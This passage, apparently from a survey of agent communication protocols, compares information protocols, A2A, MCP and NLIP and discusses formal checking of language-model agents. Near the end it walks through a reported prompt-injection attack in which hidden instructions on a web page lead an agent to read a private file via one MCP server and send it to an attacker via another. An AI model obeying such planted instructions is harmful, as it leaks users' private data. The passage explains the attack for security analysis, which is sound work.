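The correct version passes Tango's checks even though the buyer may pay before the seller ships. Liveness means only that the seller can still ship, and Singh points out that a protocol can never require an agent to send a message. A designer who wants to protect the buyer therefore also needs commitments. Conversely, a protocol can pass every test on its commitments and still contain a race, because those tests often assume that all agents see the same sequence of events.

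### Agents built on information protocols

Christie, Singh and Chopra (2023) introduced Kiko, a way of programming agents so that they follow an information protocol. Each agent has an adapter between its program and the network. The adapter records the messages sent and received, and gives the program a partly completed form for each message it may legally send next. Suppose a buyer has requested figs and jam and has paid for the figs. The adapter provides two forms, one for a new request and one for paying for the jam. The program can fill in any of these forms, and the adapter checks that the completed forms don't conflict before sending them.

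Christie and colleagues proved that the programming model is sound and complete with respect to the runs a protocol allows. An agent that sends all its messages through its adapter is therefore at least weakly conformant, in Endriss's sense, and needs no separate test, although other agents may bypass their adapters.

Kiko doesn't need a network that delivers messages reliably or in order. Sending the same message twice does no harm, because the second copy contains no new information. Mandrake, a related system that Chopra and colleagues describe, uses this when an expected message doesn't arrive. A seller that has shipped the goods but received no payment cannot tell whether the payment got lost or the buyer never sent it. In their example, the seller sends a reminder every day, up to five times, until the payment arrives. *Splee* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2017) extends BSPL with messages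 to several receivers and with roles that agents assign during a run, both of which would be useful in an auction.

In their 2025 paper, Chopra and colleagues also argue against fixed libraries of message types. A "quote" can be the last trading price on a stock exchange or an offer to sell, and a short list of general acts can't cover every such meaning. This is a fair criticism of FIPA's library, but it applies less to CommOnt, where a designer can put the first kind of quote under Assertive and the second under Commissive, and each inherits suitable effects. Information protocols and an ontology of acts could complement each other, since BSPL determines when an agent may send a quote and the ontology records what kind of act the quote is.

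### Agent2Agent: tasks with states, messages without types

In a language-model agent, a large language model decides what to do and writes the messages. Agent2Agent (A2A) is the main protocol for communication between such agents. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into it in August 2025, and version 1.0, the first stable specification, followed in March 2026. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* set a goal of letting agents work together without access to each other's internal state, which rules out any semantics that requires an observer to inspect their beliefs.

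The data model in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* has no field for the type of communicative act. A message has an identifier, content and a role, which shows only whether the client or the server sent it. It may also have metadata and links to a conversation or a task. The closest thing to act types is the state of a task:

| Communicative act | Closest equivalent in A2A | Where they differ |
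|---|---|---|
| Request | A message from the client | The message may just as well be a question, an answer or a remark |
| Accept | Task state `submitted` or `working` | The agent may still reject the task |
| Reject | Task state `rejected` | It also covers giving up after work has begun |
| Inform | A message from the agent, or an artifact, meaning an output of the task | An artifact may be a picture or a program |

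Other states cover completion, failure, cancellation and waiting for the client's input or authentication. The definitions, each a sentence or two of English, specify which states are final, but no axiom defines an agent's obligations once a task is in a given state.

The example of the two weather stations applies almost unchanged to A2A. A server may answer a client's message with either a message or a task whose state changes over time. One station can therefore create a task for a temperature request and attach the reading later, while another sends the reading at once. By default, the operation waits until the task has finished or needs something from the client, which hides the difference in timing from the client. The responses still have different structures, so the client's program has to handle both.

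The missing axioms matter most for acceptance. A task is `submitted` when the agent has acknowledged it, and the agent may reject it later if it determines that it "can't or won't proceed". Suppose an agent acknowledges a translation task, works on it for a week and then rejects it. If a designer places `submitted` under Accept, the agent committed to translate, and its rejection leaves that commitment unfulfilled, so an auditor would report a breach. If `submitted` only confirms receipt, the agent made no commitment. Both readings fit the specification, so two suppliers can follow A2A and still disagree about whether the client has a claim.

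A2A has no defined acts for bargaining either. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) presents a reference model for organisations that use many agents. The model relies on A2A for negotiation and consensus, but the paper notes that the A2A specification does not define these as such.

Communicative acts can be added to A2A through extensions. An agent's card, the description it publishes of itself, can list extensions and mark any that clients must understand and comply with. Messages can name the extensions they use. A group of suppliers could publish an extension that puts a class of communicative act in each message's metadata, along with axioms for its effects. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) describes a comparable profile for nuclear regulation, which gives A2A's cards, messages, tasks and artifacts regulatory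 meanings. Under this profile, two agents exchange cards before any work begins to establish whether they have the authority to deal with each other.

### The Model Context Protocol: calls, questions and retries

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, mainly connects agents to tools and data. Requests are easier to recognise than in A2A because an agent sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments. The server's result corresponds to an inform. The July 2026 version, announced by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, also copies the method and the tool's name into the message headers, so a gateway can identify the kind of call without reading the content. The name does not establish what the tool does to the world, since a name such as `search` has no more formal meaning than an English verb.

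The same version changed how a server asks for something in the middle of a call. The server now returns a result of type `input_required` with its questions, and the client repeats the original call with the answers attached. If the private hospital offered its help as an MCP tool, the conversation would go like this:

1. The nurse's agent calls the hospital's tool for requesting help.
2. The hospital's server returns `input_required` and asks for the insurance details.
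3. The nurse's agent repeats the call and adds the details.
4. The server returns the hospital's decision.

The first and third messages are both requests under the effect axioms. If each has its own identifier, as seemed wise for repeated requests, the hospital's reply ends only the second conditional commitment, and the first stays open. The axioms would need another rule making a retry replace the call it repeats.

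MCP has words for accepting and rejecting, but only in answers to a server's questions. In the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, `accept` means that the user approved the request and submitted the data, `decline` that the user explicitly refused, and `cancel` that the user dismissed the question. An `accept` thus combines an acceptance and an inform. In CommOnt's terms, `decline` is a rejection, whereas `cancel` arguably leaves the request unanswered. According to the documentation for MCP's Ruby toolkit, the client checks accepted data against a schema before returning it. This check can establish that a string has the form of an email address, but not that the address belongs to the user.

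Some rules in the Model Context Protocol (2026) concern the conversation as a whole. For example, a server may ask the client a question only while processing one of the client's requests. Earlier versions only recommended this. An observer with a complete log can check the rule, much as it can check the order of messages in FIPA's Request protocol.

The 2026 version also removed sessions, so each request is independent of those before it. A server that needs to keep state between requests gives the client an explicit handle, which the model passes back in later calls. Commitments persist across messages, so a monitor for MCP has to keep its own record of them and use these handles to identify related calls.

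### NLIP: meaning left to the receiver

Ecma International (2025), a standards organisation, published five standards and a technical report on the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) on 10 December 2025. Ecma describes NLIP as an "envelope protocol" that replaces hard-coded programming interfaces. The protocol covers conversations between agents and between people and agents.

The core standard, Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025), has an optional `MessageType` field that could indicate a communicative act, but it reserves only the value `control`, for messages about policies and configuration. Any other value marks an ordinary data message, and the standard lets the receiver decide how to interpret that value. A hospital's agent may therefore put `reject` in this field, but a nurse's agent can ignore the field, or take `reject` to mean that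 the hospital rejects only the wording of the request, and still conform to the standard.

NLIP thus has no fixed equivalents of request, accept, reject and inform, and agents convey these acts only through the text of their messages. The standard's requirements are mostly procedural. A server must respond to a client's initial message, and every agent must return certain tokens unchanged so that its partner can recognise the conversation. These tokens serve much the same purpose as KQML's `:reply-with` label. Every implementation must at least process English text, but conformance doesn't depend on how well it understands that text.

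### Typed messages and shared terms

Some recent work reintroduces act types. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists eight types for language-model agents, based on FIPA's: inform, request, propose, accept, reject, query, confirm and failure. Its definitions return to mental attitudes, so an `inform` means that the sender believes the content, and a `request` means that the sender wants the receiver to do something. An observer cannot check whether a language model has these attitudes. The list also has a single `accept`, which is defined in terms of proposals but illustrated by confirming a task assignment. In FIPA's library these could be two different acts, `accept-proposal` and `agree`.

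Another way to reduce misunderstanding is to standardise the content of messages rather than their force. In *G2CP* (2026), agents refer to the nodes of one shared graph. Specialised agents follow different kinds of links, but all use the same identifiers for the same things, so they don't need to align vocabularies while running. This works well for agents in one organisation. Two hospitals with separate records would first have to build the shared graph, which is much the same task as aligning their ontologies.

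*GenCoord* (2026) applies commitments to embodied agents, which carry out tasks in a world and have information their partners lack. It compares two ways for a pair of agents to form a commitment. In one, they talk in natural language with added control markers, using at most eight model calls. In the other, the sender writes its own share of the work and the continuation it requests in a short formal language, and a program checks both. The two methods use the same model (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash), tasks, skills and commitment checks.

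The experiment in *GenCoord* resembles comparing protocols by their effects, since it treats a long conversation and a short formula as two ways to reach the same kind of commitment. A language model has to learn the formal notation from examples in its prompt, and *GenCoord* counts these examples in each method's input tokens, an overhead that effect axioms leave out.

### Checking language-model agents

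*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) places a checking program between agents that negotiate over A2A. The program tests each message during the negotiation against fixed conditions, such as a requirement that an acceptance refer to an offer that is still open. The paper deliberately gives up the completeness of model checking for speed, so a message can pass every test and still lead to a dead end. In Purchase No Ship, for example, accepting the quote is legal, and only an analysis of the whole protocol shows that the run can't finish afterwards.

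Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, did apply model checking, to MCP, A2A and three other agent protocols. Their system, AgentThread, works from the text of the specifications:

1. Researchers collect the specifications, schemas and software libraries.
2. A partly automated step extracts the rules and records whether each is mandatory, recommended or optional.
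3. The system translates the rules into TLA+, a language for describing how systems change state.
4. A model checker searches for runs that violate a security property.
5. Where possible, the system replays such a run against real software.

If a rule has two possible readings, the model allows both and the checker explores both. This would be a sensible way to treat A2A's `submitted` state.

Zheng and colleagues report 35 specification-level problems, supported by 80 tests on real implementations, and 30 further failures that appear only when protocols are combined. They count a problem as a violation only if a mandatory rule forbids the behaviour. For instance, MCP only recommends obtaining the user's consent, so software that skips this has a gap but doesn't violate the standard.

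Their main example is an attack that the security company Snyk reported. A user asks an agent to summarise a web page that contains hidden instructions. The agent fetches the page through one MCP server, reads a private file through another, and uses the first server again to send the file to the attacker. Every message is valid, and by the axioms for communicative acts the agent made three requests and received three answers, so nothing would look wrong. An effect-based analysis could detect the leak only if the designer had included a fluent for who has learned the file's contents.

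AgentThread checks properties concerning identity, authority, consent, content integrity and audit records. It doesn't check whether an agent that takes on a task is obliged to complete it. The commitment logics of Bentahar and colleagues could express that obligation, but someone would first have to decide what A2A's states commit an agent to.

### The case for plain language

Current protocols leave so much to the model for good reasons. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) points out that natural language can convey nuance, context and social cues that a formal agent language cannot encode, although it also describes formal languages as verifiable and reliable. *Beyond Message Passing* argues that KQML and FIPA-ACL are hard to scale and to connect with web interfaces because they rely on formal ontologies. A language model can also read a type of message it has never seen, so it would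 have understood agent F's first question about the mailbox.

Critics reply that two agents can each make sense of a message yet disagree on what it means. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) argues that A2A, MCP and NLIP standardise the format of messages but not their meaning, so a well-formed message can still be ambiguous. It makes a similar complaint about FIPA, whose ontology field was only a label, with no way to align two different ontologies. CommOnt partly answers that complaint, if both suppliers connect their own classes to the shared ones.

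A compromise is to let agents write freely and classify their messages afterwards. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does this for research, using Searle's five classes to classify language-model agents' messages in the social deduction game *Among Us*. A monitor could use the same classes to decide which effect axioms apply to each message, but a misclassified message could lead it to apply the wrong axioms and reach wrong conclusions.

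Suppose a seller's agent writes, "The plums will be there on Friday." It may have sent this as a forecast, while the buyer's agent interprets it as a promise. By Chopra and Singh's definition, the two agents are then not interoperable, because the buyer's agent (the creditor) infers a commitment that the seller's agent (the debtor) does not. An agent with a more capable model might detect the ambiguity and ask for clarification, but it couldn't tell from the sentence alone which reading was intended. A single field marking the message as a promise would remove the doubt, even if the rest stayed in plain English.
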